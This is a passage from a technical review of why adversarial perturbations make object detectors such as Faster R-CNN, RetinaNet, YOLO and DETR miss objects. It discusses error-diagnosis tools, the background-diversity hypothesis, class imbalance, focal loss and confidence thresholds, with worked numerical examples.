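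Miller and colleagues also report that in every case of background classification, the proposal network had reliably picked out the object as likely, and the classifier then rejected it. They suggest a warning system that flags regions with high objectness but no reported box. However, the finding is partly true by definition. An object can only enter this group if a box that fits it reached the classifier, and in their Faster R-CNN only the 1,000 candidates with the highest objectness do so. The COCO test pictures contain about seven labelled objects each, so a candidate can reach the top 1,000 without a high score. Building such a warning system would require knowing how high the objectness was and how often empty regions score equally high.

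More recent work on warning systems uses other signals. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor for automated driving on features from the detector's layers. The paper labels a training picture as an error if the detector missed at least one object, whatever the cause.

### Diagnoses from the output alone

Other tools classify errors without looking inside the detector. They build on *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem et al., 2012), which studied detectors from before the neural-network era. The paper found that sensitivity to object size, badly placed boxes and confusion with similar objects harmed performance most.

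A widely used successor comes from Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*. TIDE sorts each false box by its label and its highest IoU with a real object:

| Highest IoU with a real object | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | Duplicate | Classification error |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Localisation error | Classification and localisation error |
| Below 0.1 | Background error | Background error |

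In TIDE, a real object is "missed" if no classification or localisation error accounts for it. TIDE's background errors are the opposite of background confusion, because in them the detector mistakes background for an object. An object that the detector mistook for background can be counted as either missed or a localisation error.

To weigh an error type, TIDE repairs all errors of that type, leaves the rest alone and measures the gain in average precision:

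$$\Delta AP_{o} = AP_{o} - AP,$$

where $AP_o$ is the score after repair $o$. Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, scored 61.7 on COCO at an IoU of 0.5. Repairing missed objects was worth 7.0 points, localisation errors 6.2, background false positives 4.1 and classification errors 3.3. Missed objects are therefore the costliest type by this measure too, but by a narrow margin.

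Miller and colleagues ran TIDE on the same COCO misses as their own five-way test. TIDE classed about half of them as missed (47.2% for Faster R-CNN and 51.9% for RetinaNet) and about 40% as localisation errors, with or without a wrong label. Most of the localisation errors came from the classifier, not from the part of the network that adjusts boxes. Regression failures caused only 2.5% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 0.1% for RetinaNet. For example, a detector may place one box neatly around a dog with a score of 0.2 and another around its hindquarters with a score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, only the second box appears in the output, so TIDE records a localisation error. The five-way test finds the first box and records background classification.

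The two methods also treat low scores differently. TIDE is designed to use boxes at all confidence levels, and by its measure RetinaNet lost slightly less to missed objects than Mask R-CNN did. At Miller and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, RetinaNet missed more objects than Faster R-CNN did. The comparison is loose, since the networks differ and TIDE measures lost precision rather than counting objects, but it suggests that many of RetinaNet's "background" objects have a well-placed box with the right label and a score just too low to report. TIDE users may also set their own cut-off. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, kept boxes with a confidence of 0.10 or more.

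Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, repaired errors in sequence instead, keeping each repair in place before making the next. He first deleted boxes on background, then moved badly placed boxes onto their objects, deleted duplicates, and finally filled in the missed objects. For FCOS on COCO, average precision rose as follows:

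| Pictures | Start | Boxes on background deleted | Boxes moved | Duplicates deleted | Misses filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 42.8 | 69.6 | 80.8 | 85.4 | 100 |
| Blurred | 33.7 | 43.1 | 56.8 | 65.3 | 100 |
| Upside down | 30.2 | 41.3 | 57.1 | 65.6 | 100 |

Borji concludes that false boxes on background, which he calls confusion with the background, are the largest error on unaltered pictures. But the gain he reports from deleting those boxes is probably too large, because it starts from 42.8, an average over ten IoU limits, while the later values appear to use only the limit of 0.5, at which FCOS scores 62.6. Starting from 62.6, deleting the false boxes gains 7.0 points and filling in misses gains 14.6. On blurred and upside-down pictures, filling in misses gains about 34 points, far more than any other repair. So ordinary damage to a picture can greatly increase misses,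 even without an attacker.

Borji analysed each category separately, so the misses he counted can include mislabelled objects as well as objects mistaken for background. He also repaired misses last, which probably exaggerates their importance. Bolya and colleagues showed that repairs made late in a sequence look more valuable, because a false box or a missed object lowers average precision more once other errors are gone. When they swapped the order of two repairs for Mask R-CNN, background false positives appeared much less important.

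### What an attack might add

None of these studies attacked a detector, but they affect how to interpret experiments that do. If an attack made every kind of failure more common in the same proportion, most missed objects on COCO would still be cases of background confusion. A high share of background confusion under attack therefore doesn't show that the attack pushes objects towards background in particular, since the attack may only worsen an existing weakness.

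No published study appears to have applied TIDE or the five-way test to adversarially perturbed pictures. The closest work is the error breakdown by Li and colleagues, in which PGD mainly added false negatives and background false positives. Their tool, like Borji's method, repairs errors in sequence. It repairs these two types last, which tends to exaggerate them. The repair order was the same for clean and attacked pictures, so it can't explain the whole increase, but TIDE might give the two types less weight.

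In *DetectorDetective*, Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues present a tool that displays Faster R-CNN's features, objectness maps and final boxes for a picture before and after a PGD attack. In one example, the attack raised objectness across an empty sky and the detector reported objects there. In another, it displaced the box around a train. In a third, the detector called a bear a dog, while the objectness map for large objects hardly changed. The examples show that PGD can disturb the proposal network as well as the classifier, but none of them shows an object vanishing, and three pictures are too few to show how often each error occurs.

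*Out-of-the-box* (2025) used blur, noise, shifts or changed pixel values to alter COCO images inside or outside the boxes that RT-DETR had drawn. Disappearance was the rarest outcome across all eight combinations of alteration and location, with 97 cases, compared with 483 changed predictions and 2,567 new ones. These alterations differ from a gradient attack, and the counts come only from the detector's output, so they don't show which part of it failed.

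To run the five-way test on an attack, researchers should record the candidates, corrected boxes and scores for each picture before and after the perturbation, then follow individual objects rather than compare overall shares. Suppose a detector misses 300 of 1,000 objects on clean pictures, 175 of them through background classification, and an attack raises the total to 800. If 465 of the 800 are background classifications, their share of the misses is still 58%. But the detector could find the 500 or more newly lost objects before the attack, so they are probably easier than the first 300 and might be missed for different reasons. A table of each object's state before and after the attack would show how many previously found objects were lost to each of the five causes. A second run with random noise of the same strength would show how much of the change can occur without noise designed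 to fool the detector.

When an attack on the proposal network succeeds, the five-way test records a proposal failure even if the detector has treated the object as background. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (2018) attacks this network directly, and *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) includes a loss term that pushes objectness towards background and distorts the candidate boxes. Researchers could identify these cases by checking whether any box fitted the object before the proposal network discarded its low-scoring candidates. Repeating the test at several confidence thresholds would separate objects whose scores fell slightly below 0.3 from those that no longer produce any response.

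The test covers only detectors with anchors, which leaves out YOLOv8 and the DETR family. For DETR, a method from *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) could help locate the failure. It trains networks to run each stage of DETR in reverse and rebuild the picture from that stage's features. On unattacked pictures, the reconstructions lost detail and background from stage to stage but kept recognisable objects. On an attacked picture, the method might show the stage at which a missed object fades, although the reversing networks would first need testing on perturbed features.

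## The explanation from the diversity of background

The five-way test can show that a classifier rejected an object as background, but not why the object's features came to resemble background rather than another category. One possible reason is that background is so varied that its features surround those of every object category.

A candidate box with 1,024 features is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The classifier divides this feature space into regions, one for each category and one for background. The argument from diversity has three steps:

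1. Background has no common appearance. A patch of sky, a fence and a frisbee share nothing except that they are not on the detector's list.
2. The detector must therefore treat all the feature space that no object category claims as background.
3. An attack pushes an object's features out of the region of its category, and almost any direction leads into background.

Some of the background in training images also closely resembles the objects a detector learns to find. If a detector's classes include dogs but not wolves, any wolf in the training images counts as background. Fast R-CNN even takes its background examples from boxes that contain part of an object from its classes. A small adversarial change to an image might then be enough to make the detector mistake a dog for background.

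The studies that measured background errors offer other explanations. Al Islam and El-Wakeel attribute the shift towards background under FGSM to reduced object confidence, and Miller and colleagues point to the excess of background boxes. Reduced confidence is compatible with the argument from diversity because it describes the change in the scores without explaining it.

### Diverse pictures and diverse features

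Background in pictures is diverse. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, describe what a recognition system must reject in the real world as having "near infinite variety". This variety causes problems for detectors that learn a category from a few examples, because many of them compare each box with a prototype, a typical feature vector for the category. *Comparison-Based Convolutional Neural Networks for Cervical Cell/Clumps Detection* (2018) reports that background is too diverse to choose good reference samples, so it builds the background prototype from those of the object categories. *Morphable Detector for Object Detection on Demand* (2021) gives background a separate score because a background prototype is hard to assign.

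A similar problem arises in detectors that have to recognise categories that were not labelled in training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Background Prompts to Discover Implicit Knowledge for Open Vocabulary Object Detection*, argue that a single learned vector for background loses the differences between the many unlabelled objects in it. Sorting background boxes into clusters and learning a separate vector for each cluster improved detection on two benchmarks. However, their detector has to recognise some of these objects later, so it needs distinctions that an ordinary detector can ignore.

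Backgrounds that look different, such as sky and pavement, can have much the same features in an ordinary detector, because it only has to learn to separate the listed categories from everything else. *DiGeo* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a detector benefits from several background vectors, or centres. A box counted as background if its features matched any of the centres better than they matched every object category. Average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 74.9 with one, five or ten learned centres and 74.6 with twenty. The learned centres moved away from the object categories but stayed close to one another. When Ma and colleagues instead fixed five centres as far apart as possible, average precision on the categories with few examples fell from 56.4 to 50.2.

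These results count against the second step of the argument, because they suggest that background occupies one fairly compact part of feature space. They come from unattacked images, though, and average precision might not reveal a change that matters only under attack.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how diversity affects the distance between an object and background. Feature space has 10 dimensions, and the features of dogs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a spread, or standard deviation, of 1 in every dimension. Background has the same centre but a spread of 3, so it lies on every side of the dogs.

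The best classifier assigns each point to the more probable class. If background has spread $s$ and is $m$ times as common as dogs, the boundary is a sphere around the shared centre with radius $r$, where

$$r^2 = \frac{20 \ln s - 2 \ln m}{1 - 1/s^2}.$$

With $s = 3$ and $m = 1$, the radius is 4.97. Small deviations in 10 dimensions add up, so few dogs lie near the centre. A typical dog is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ away from the centre and has to move only 1.81 outwards to be classified as background.

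Now suppose the detector also recognises horses, with a spread of 1 and a centre 12 away from the dogs' centre. The plane halfway between the two animals is 6 from the dogs' centre, farther than the boundary with background, so even a push straight towards the horses reaches background first. At the halfway point, background is about 150 times as probable as either animal.

The table shows the effect of making background more common or more diverse. It leaves out the horses. The attack moves dogs a distance of 2 straight outwards and background the same distance straight inwards.

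| Background | Boundary radius | Dogs lost, no attack | Dogs lost, attack | Background called dog, no attack | Background called dog, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 3, as common as dogs | 4.97 | 0.6% | 55% | 1.3% | 14% |
| Spread 3, 100 times as common | 3.79 | 16% | 98% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Spread 10, as common as dogs | 6.82 | under 0.001% | 1% | under 0.001% | 0.005% |

Making background more diverse moves its boundary away from the dogs, whereas making it more common brings the boundary closer. Increasing the spread from 3 to 10 makes background about 170,000 times less dense at the dogs' centre, because the same amount of background fills a much larger space. The halfway point between dogs and horses is then no longer classified as background, so pushing a dog straight towards the horses can get it classified as a horse. Background is still the nearest wrong class for a typical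 dog, at a distance of 3.66 compared with about 6 for horses. The two distances become equal only at a background spread of about 66.

Diversity puts background on every side of an object, but how easily an attack succeeds depends on how dense the background is near the object. Spreading the same amount of background more thinly therefore makes the object harder to attack. For example, adding wolves to the background would bring the boundary closer to the dogs, while replacing some of the wolves with pictures of the sea would move it away, even though the background would become more diverse.

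Dhamija and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and reject everything else. Training it to reject letters also protected it from mistaking colour photographs for digits, but training it to reject photographs did not protect it from mistaking letters for digits. Letters resemble digits more closely than photographs do, so the network has to draw a tighter boundary around each digit to reject them.

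### Directions that lead to background

Even when background lies on every side, a small push in a random direction rarely reaches it. In the example with a spread of 3 and equal numbers, an outward push of length 2 turns 55% of dogs into background, but an equally long push in a random direction turns only about 5%. A random direction is usually almost at right angles to the outward one, so little of the push goes outward.

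The difference is far greater for real pictures because they have more dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is not too curved, a random push must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best-chosen push to change a classifier's answer, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels, the factor is 960. The third step of the argument is therefore wrong for small random pushes. An attack can still succeed because it computes its direction, but the outcome depends on which boundaries are close in the directions it finds.

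Some attacks make image classifiers give most pictures one of the same few labels. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes how to compute a single perturbation that fools a network on most pictures. On one network, such a perturbation changed the label of 85% of pictures, compared with 10% for random noise of the same strength. On another, most of the pictures whose labels changed received one of a few "dominant labels", although the method does not target any particular label. The paper suggests that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures. If so, background could be the dominant label of a detector.

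*FG-UAP* (2022) gives evidence for a different explanation. Its perturbations also produced dominant labels, and the most common one was always the label that the network gave to the perturbation by itself. The perturbation may therefore act like a faint picture of that category laid over every photograph. A detector would probably treat a faint pattern containing no listed object as background. So this explanation also predicts background confusion, but it doesn't require background to be large or diverse.

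### The shape of the background region

In the worked example, background is everything outside a sphere. The last layer of Faster R-CNN's classifier cannot produce such a boundary. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves that when a linear layer and a softmax produce the class probabilities, the region where a given class is most probable is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If background lay on opposite sides of the dogs, a line between the two sides would pass through the dogs, so the dogs would be classified as background too.

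The same restriction applies to DETR's "no object" label, but it concerns only the most probable class. Regions where no category reaches the confidence threshold can still lie on several sides of a category.

Many directions in this layer also have no effect on the probabilities. With 80 categories and one background class, the probabilities depend on at most 80 independent directions, so if the layer has 1,024 features, at least 944 other directions change nothing. The additional background centres in the experiment by Ma and colleagues would have removed the convexity restriction, because background could then consist of several separate regions. They barely changed accuracy, which suggests that separate background regions were of little use to the detector.

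The layout in RetinaNet and YOLOv8 is closer to the reverse of the worked example. Each category's score depends on a weighted sum of the features, so it is below the threshold on one side of a flat boundary. These detectors treat the points where every score is below the threshold as background, and those points form a convex region. Object categories can surround this region, but not the other way around.

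Background may lie near the middle of such a space. Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit recogniser without any background examples and measured the length of its feature vectors, which is their distance from zero. The average length was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters, which the network had never seen, so it responded weakly to unfamiliar shapes. If detectors behave the same way, background produces weak features and therefore lies close to every object category. An attack that weakens an object's features would then make the detector mistake it for background, however varied background is.

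Background could still surround objects in the space of pictures, where attacks operate. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, explains that the pictures a network assigns to one class form a union of flat-sided regions, which may be disconnected. The layers before the last can fold a complicated arrangement of pictures into a simple arrangement of features. The claim that background surrounds objects could therefore be true of pictures but false of features.

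### Why background might be mistaken for objects instead

Diversity also supports the opposite prediction, that a detector should often mistake background for objects, because a varied class is harder to learn than a uniform one. The theory comes from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which studies why some classes are more robust than others. It proves that for two equally common Gaussian classes with different centres and spreads, even the best flat boundary gives the class with the larger spread a higher error rate.

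Another invented example shows the effect in one dimension. Objects are centred at −2 with a spread of 1, and background is centred at 2 with a spread of 2. The best single threshold is at −0.34, where the detector mistakes 5% of objects for background and 12% of background for objects. If the detector must resist pushes of up to 0.5, the best threshold moves to −0.08, and the two error rates on clean data become 3% and 15%. Xu and colleagues proved the general result that adversarial training moves the boundary towards the more varied class, which raises that class's error rate and lowers the other's.

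They found similar differences between classes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. An attack on an adversarially trained network caused errors on 82.7% of cat pictures but only 34.3% of car pictures. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that cats were the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models.

Detectors do mistake unfamiliar background for objects. Dhamija and colleagues tested a digit recogniser that had a background class trained on letters. It placed most Devanagari characters in the background region, but many fell among the digits. When the threshold let only one in 1,000 of these characters pass as a digit, the network still recognised 44% of real digits, while a network without the background class recognised none. A version trained to produce features near zero for background recognised 91%. A catch-all background class therefore helps, but it doesn't capture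 everything outside the object categories, and the second step of the argument requires that it does.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*, found the same kind of error in full-size detectors. They collected 3,772 photographs that contained no objects from COCO's categories and added them to the usual COCO test pictures. YOLOv9-E, a large YOLO model, reported objects in the new photographs, which lowered its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 72.8 to 65.7. Detectors often mistook koalas, sea lions and dugongs for bears. Liu and colleagues did not perturb the pictures, and they chose photographs that had fooled another detector, so the drop does not show how common such errors are in ordinary pictures.

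An attack can change whether objects or background have the higher error rate. In the first row of the worked example's table, background has the higher error rate without an attack (1.3%, compared with 0.6% for dogs), but dogs have the higher rate under attack (55%, compared with 14% for background). Dogs lie close together just inside the boundary, so a push of length 2 carries more than half of them across, while most background lies too far from the boundary to cross it. In the one-dimensional example, with the threshold at −0.34, objects have the higher error rate once the push exceeds about 1. The prediction that background is mistaken for objects may therefore hold for clean pictures and weak attacks but fail for strong ones.

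A detector can miss nearly all its objects and still make most of its errors on background, because the number of errors depends on the number of boxes as well as the error rate. In the second row of the table, the attack turns 98% of dogs into background and only 4% of background into dogs. But there are 100 times as many background boxes as dog boxes, so that 4% amounts to about four false dogs for every real one.

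The spread of a class may also matter less than its distance from other classes. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. A class's accuracy under attack was clearly related to its average distance from the other classes, but not apparently to its spread. Cats were the least robust class when a network was trained on cats and four other animals, but the most robust when one was trained on the same cat pictures and four classes of non-animals. Under attack, networks mistook cats mostly for similar classes, especially dogs.

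This suggests that a detector is likely to mistake an object for background if lookalikes in the training pictures count as background, and to give it the wrong name if the lookalikes have a category of their own. Ma and colleagues found that background can lie closer to some categories than to others. When they adapted a detector using only categories with few examples, the background centre could be close to the centres of those categories. When they also used full training data for the other categories, training could separate all the object centres from background. Rare categories may therefore be more easily mistaken for background.

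All this work on class-wise robustness concerns image classifiers without a background class, most of them adversarially trained. When Xu and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it misclassified 100% of the pictures in every class, so the test revealed no difference in robustness between classes. The theory may therefore describe adversarially trained detectors better than the ordinary detectors used in most attack experiments.

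### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is correct, background should be the nearest wrong class for most detected objects. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, gives a method for measuring this in the last layer of an image classifier. For a box with features $z$ and category $i$, the distance to the flat boundary with class $j$ is

$$d_j = \frac{(w_i - w_j)\cdot z + b_i - b_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert},$$

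where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the last layer. (Yousefzadeh adds the constraint that features cannot be negative, which can make the distance longer.) Researchers could calculate these distances for every object that Faster R-CNN finds on clean pictures and then attack the pictures. Objects closest to background should disappear, and objects closest to another category should get that category's name. For RetinaNet and YOLOv8, the equivalent comparison is between the push that lowers the correct score below the threshold and the push that raises another score above it.

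Such a result would show that background is close to objects, but not that its diversity is the reason. To test diversity, researchers could train three detectors on the same number of background boxes: one on a narrow range of background, one on a wider range that looks nothing like the objects, and one on a set with many lookalikes. The wider range should increase background confusion if diversity itself causes it, but only the lookalikes should if the cause is the density of background examples that resemble the objects. Experiments with altered scenes or altered training can approximate this comparison.

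*Exploring Robust Features for Few-Shot Object Detection in Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes the background of ordinary photographs as "highly variable", while satellite pictures contain a limited number of backgrounds. If the argument from diversity is correct, the same attack should cause less background confusion in satellite pictures than in ordinary photographs. A comparison would have to account for object size, because objects in satellite pictures are often small.

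To test whether attacks also turn background into objects, researchers could apply equally strong perturbations to boxes with and without objects and compare the error rates per box. Repeating the comparison at several strengths would show whether the order of the two error rates reverses, as it does in the worked example.

Examining the features of lost objects could also show which layout of background is correct. If background surrounds each category, an attack should scatter these features in many directions. If background corresponds to weak features, the attack should shorten the feature vectors and bring them close together, whatever the objects' categories.

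## The explanations from class imbalance and score thresholds

A detector could mistake objects for background even if all background looked alike, because it is trained on far more background boxes than object boxes and outputs no detection wherever all its scores are low. An untargeted attack also tends to hide objects, because the loss it raises includes a term for every object the detector should find.

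### The excess of background boxes

Miller and colleagues counted 163,206 candidates for one picture in RetinaNet and 1,000 in Faster R-CNN. Nearly all the candidates in each detector are background, an excess called foreground-background imbalance. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2019), in *Imbalance Problems in Object Detection*, point out that it does not depend on how many examples of each category a dataset has, because datasets contain no labels for background. *Foreground-Background Imbalance Problem in Deep Object Detectors* (2020) attributes it to the large number of places a detector has to search. Adding more photographs of dogs would not remove the imbalance, because each photograph also adds thousands of background boxes.

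Imbalance lowers the scores of doubtful boxes. Suppose a box has features that are $r$ times as common on dogs as on background, training uses $m$ background boxes for every dog box, and the loss gives a dog box $w$ times the weight of a background box. A network that minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss perfectly then gives the box a raw score, or logit, of

$$z = \ln r - \ln m + \ln w .$$

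A threshold of 0.25 after the sigmoid corresponds to a logit of −1.1. With equal weights and 1,000 background boxes per dog box, the detector reports a dog only if the features are at least 333 times as common on dogs as on background. With three background boxes per dog box, the features only need to be more common on dogs than on background. An attack that removes part of the evidence for a dog is therefore more likely to hide the dog when the ratio is 1,000 to 1.

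Most detectors don't train on the raw ratio, however. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Faster R-CNN's proposal network trains on 128 object anchors and 128 background anchors at a time. Its classifier trains on 16 object boxes and 48 background boxes per picture, and uses extra background boxes when there are too few object boxes. YOLO keeps all the boxes but halves the loss from those on background. RetinaNet trains on every anchor except a few borderline ones. Background accounts for a larger share of RetinaNet's misses, which fits the imbalance explanation, but part of that difference comes from how the five-way test sorts failures.

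Subtracting the same amount from every logit has the same effect as raising the threshold. Imbalance is a separate cause of misses only if it also damages what the network learns.

### Focal loss and the low starting score

Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that imbalance can do such damage. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, which is the score for an object box and one minus the score for a background box. Cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_t$, so even boxes that the network classifies correctly have a small loss, and these losses add up. Counting one score per box, 100,000 background boxes with a score of 0.01 contribute about 1,005 to the loss, while 100 object boxes with a score of 0.1 contribute only about 230. Training can then reduce the loss more by slightly lowering the scores of background boxes than by raising the scores of object boxes.

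With equal weights for object and background boxes, RetinaNet reached an average precision of 30.2 on COCO. When object boxes had a ninth of the weight of background boxes, average precision fell to 0.0. A uniform shift in the logits doesn't change the order of the boxes, so it could cause this collapse only by pushing scores below RetinaNet's cut-off of 0.05. If that didn't happen, the network must have failed to learn to recognise objects. Giving object boxes 999 times the weight of background boxes, which roughly cancels an imbalance of 1,000 to 1, did much less harm, with an average precision of 25.1.

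Focal loss instead reduces the weight of boxes that the network already gets right:

$$FL(p_t) = -\alpha_t (1-p_t)^{\gamma} \ln p_t .$$

Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best. Leaving $\alpha_t$ aside, this cuts the background total in the example from 1,005 to 0.1 and the object total only from 230 to 187. Average precision rose to 34.0, from 31.1 with the best weighting of plain cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, the best $\alpha_t$ was 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background. Background boxes could have three times the weight of object boxes because the easy ones now added little to the loss. Most of the remaining background loss came from a small fraction of hard boxes, so focal loss concentrates training on the background that most resembles objects.

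Focal loss also makes a perfect network's scores differ from the true probabilities, which they would match under cross-entropy. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives these scores. A box with a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding a dog would score about 0.05 instead of 0.001, and one with a 90% chance would score about 0.6 instead of 0.9. Focal loss thus offsets some of the imbalance for boxes unlikely to hold a dog, but it lowers the scores of boxes likely to hold one.

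The same threshold can therefore be stricter for one detector than for another. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), which describes a defence against patches that hide objects, notes that most YOLO boxes could score below 0.95 while most Faster R-CNN boxes could score above it. The paper compares detectors at equal recall on clean pictures instead of at equal thresholds for this reason. Miller and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 for both detectors when they compared misses.

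Lin and colleagues also changed the scores with which training begins. A new network normally gives every category a score near 0.5. With 100,000 boxes and 80 categories, that makes about eight million background scores with a loss of 0.69 each, and RetinaNet's first training run with cross-entropy failed. They then set the starting offset of the last layer to

$$b = -\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}, \qquad \pi = 0.01,$$

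which is about −4.6 and gives every category a score of about 0.01. An untrained RetinaNet therefore reports nothing, and training has to raise the scores of boxes on objects. But the results barely depended on the exact value of $\pi$, so the low starting score probably stabilises training without leaving a lasting preference for background.

### Why a missed object needs fewer changes than a renamed one

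Suppose YOLOv8 assigns a box around a dog logits of 1.0 for "dog" and −3 for "cat", which correspond to scores of 0.73 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector stops reporting the dog once the "dog" logit falls by 2.1. For it to report only a cat, the "dog" logit must fall by the same amount and the "cat" logit must also rise by 1.9.

How much harder this makes renaming depends on how the two logits respond to the pixels. If they respond equally strongly but to unrelated changes, the shortest perturbation that renames the dog is about 1.35 times as long as the shortest one that hides it, because $\sqrt{2.1^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 2.8$. If the changes that remove evidence for a dog also add evidence for a cat, renaming may not need a larger perturbation than hiding. If a perturbation weakens the features in general, both scores fall, which hides the dog. Renaming is also easier than the example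 suggests, because the new label could be any of the 79 other COCO categories.

In YOLOv3, lowering the objectness score alone can make the detector miss an object in every category. An attack that makes the detector assign the wrong category must change the class scores and keep the objectness score high.

Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, attacked each part of the loss of YOLOv4, which also has an objectness score. They used ten steps of PGD, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels, on KITTI, where the detector's mean average precision was 80.1 on clean pictures. Attacking objectness did the most damage, lowering precision by 55.8 points, compared with 10.7 for box positions and 9.6 for class scores. But their version of KITTI had only three categories, so the class attack had few wrong labels to choose from.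 The 55.8 points also don't measure missed objects alone, because the objectness attack produced many false boxes in their example pictures.

### How many objects a lower threshold recovers

If objects vanish because their scores fall slightly below the threshold, lowering the threshold should recover them. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested this in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, using digital patches designed to hide a person. They counted only pictures in which the detector still found the person when the patch was plain grey. For YOLO11s, a small YOLO model, the attack succeeded on 83.8% of these pictures at a threshold of 0.7 and on 67.2% at 0.1. For GDINO-Tiny, a detector that matches image regions to words, success fell from 81.2% at a threshold of 0.4 to 4.5% at 0.1. The patch had therefore left most of GDINO-Tiny's scores between the two thresholds,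 but it had pushed most of YOLO11s's scores below 0.1 or moved its boxes.

These patches were designed to hide people, so the results show how far scores fall in such an attack, not how often an untargeted attack hides objects. Liang and colleagues also looked only at boxes labelled "person", so a person mislabelled as a dog would count as missing.

They also tested five models that combine vision and language. Three write the coordinates of a box as ordinary text, with no confidence threshold. Two of the three always produced a box, and the third left it out in fewer than 1% of pictures. When the attack succeeded, these three models usually put the box in the wrong place, whereas YOLO11s produced no box in 93% of its failures. This supports the idea that a threshold makes "nothing there" the default answer, although the language models may also have produced boxes because the prompts asked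 for one. Detectors with a threshold don't always fail by missing the object, however. On street scenes from Waymo, GDINO-Tiny failed on 62.1% of pictures but produced no box on only 8.8%.

Scores can also fall without an attacker. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which a version of Faster R-CNN, with thresholds tuned on one set of driving pictures, mostly missed objects when tested on another. It also cites a study in which recalibrating the scores on foggy street scenes made them more trustworthy, but the fog still made the box positions less accurate.

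The strongest evidence that the threshold is not the whole explanation also comes from images without an attack. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved COCO objects onto new backgrounds and counted how many still had at least one box with an IoU of 0.5 or more, whatever its confidence. In the scenes least typical of the objects, this number fell by 22.5%, while the mean best score fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold recovered only part of the lost recall. However, the comparison may understate the fall in scores, because the mean covers only objects that had a well-placed box both before and after the change. If the software discards very low scores before the count, an object whose score collapsed would also look like one with no box.

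### How an untargeted attack creates misses and false boxes together

A simplified detection loss has one sum over the boxes on objects, $O$, and one over the boxes on background, $B$:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in O} \ln s_i \; - \; \lambda \sum_{j \in B} \ln (1 - s_j),$$

where $s$ is the score of a box and $\lambda$ is the weight of background. With $z$ for the logit behind each score, the gradient with respect to the picture is

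$$\nabla_x L = -\sum_{i \in O} (1-s_i)\, \nabla_x z_i \; + \; \lambda \sum_{j \in B} s_j \, \nabla_x z_j .$$

An attack that follows this gradient lowers the scores of boxes on objects and raises those of boxes on background. These two aims often don't compete, because FGSM and PGD limit the change to each pixel separately. Changing the sky to create a false bird doesn't reduce how much the attack can change the pixels on the dog. Misses and false boxes can therefore increase together, as they did on the Duckiebot frames.

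The present score of a box determines how strongly the attack pushes on its logit. The table gives the size of this push for cross-entropy with $\lambda = 1$ and for focal loss with the settings that Lin and colleagues chose:

| Box | Score | Push, cross-entropy | Push, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear object | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| Doubtful object | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Background that resembles an object | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.017 |
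| Plain background | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |

Under cross-entropy, ten plain background boxes count as much as one clear object, so the many background boxes in a picture can outweigh the objects. Under focal loss, it takes more than 300 plain background boxes to match one clear object, and the attack concentrates on doubtful objects and on background that already resembles an object. The balance between missed objects and false boxes therefore depends on the training loss and on how many boxes of each kind a picture contains.

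The balance also shifts during a PGD attack, because the pushes change with the scores at every step. Under cross-entropy, a background box whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.5 receives 50 times its original push, so a false box's score can grow quickly once it starts to rise. The same applies to wrong names in detectors that score each category separately. In the dog example, the initial push is 0.27 on the dog's logit and only 0.05 on the cat's, but the push on the cat's logit grows if the cat's score rises. This might explain why stop signs became vehicles under PGD on the Duckiebot frames, while FGSM mainly lowered confidence. The false boxes on those frames fit this explanation less well, since FGSM produced more of them than PGD did.

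The two aims can conflict near an object. A box around a dog's hindquarters may count as background in training, so the attack pushes that box's score up and pushes down the score of the box around the whole dog. If this succeeds, the detector reports the dog in the wrong place instead of missing it.

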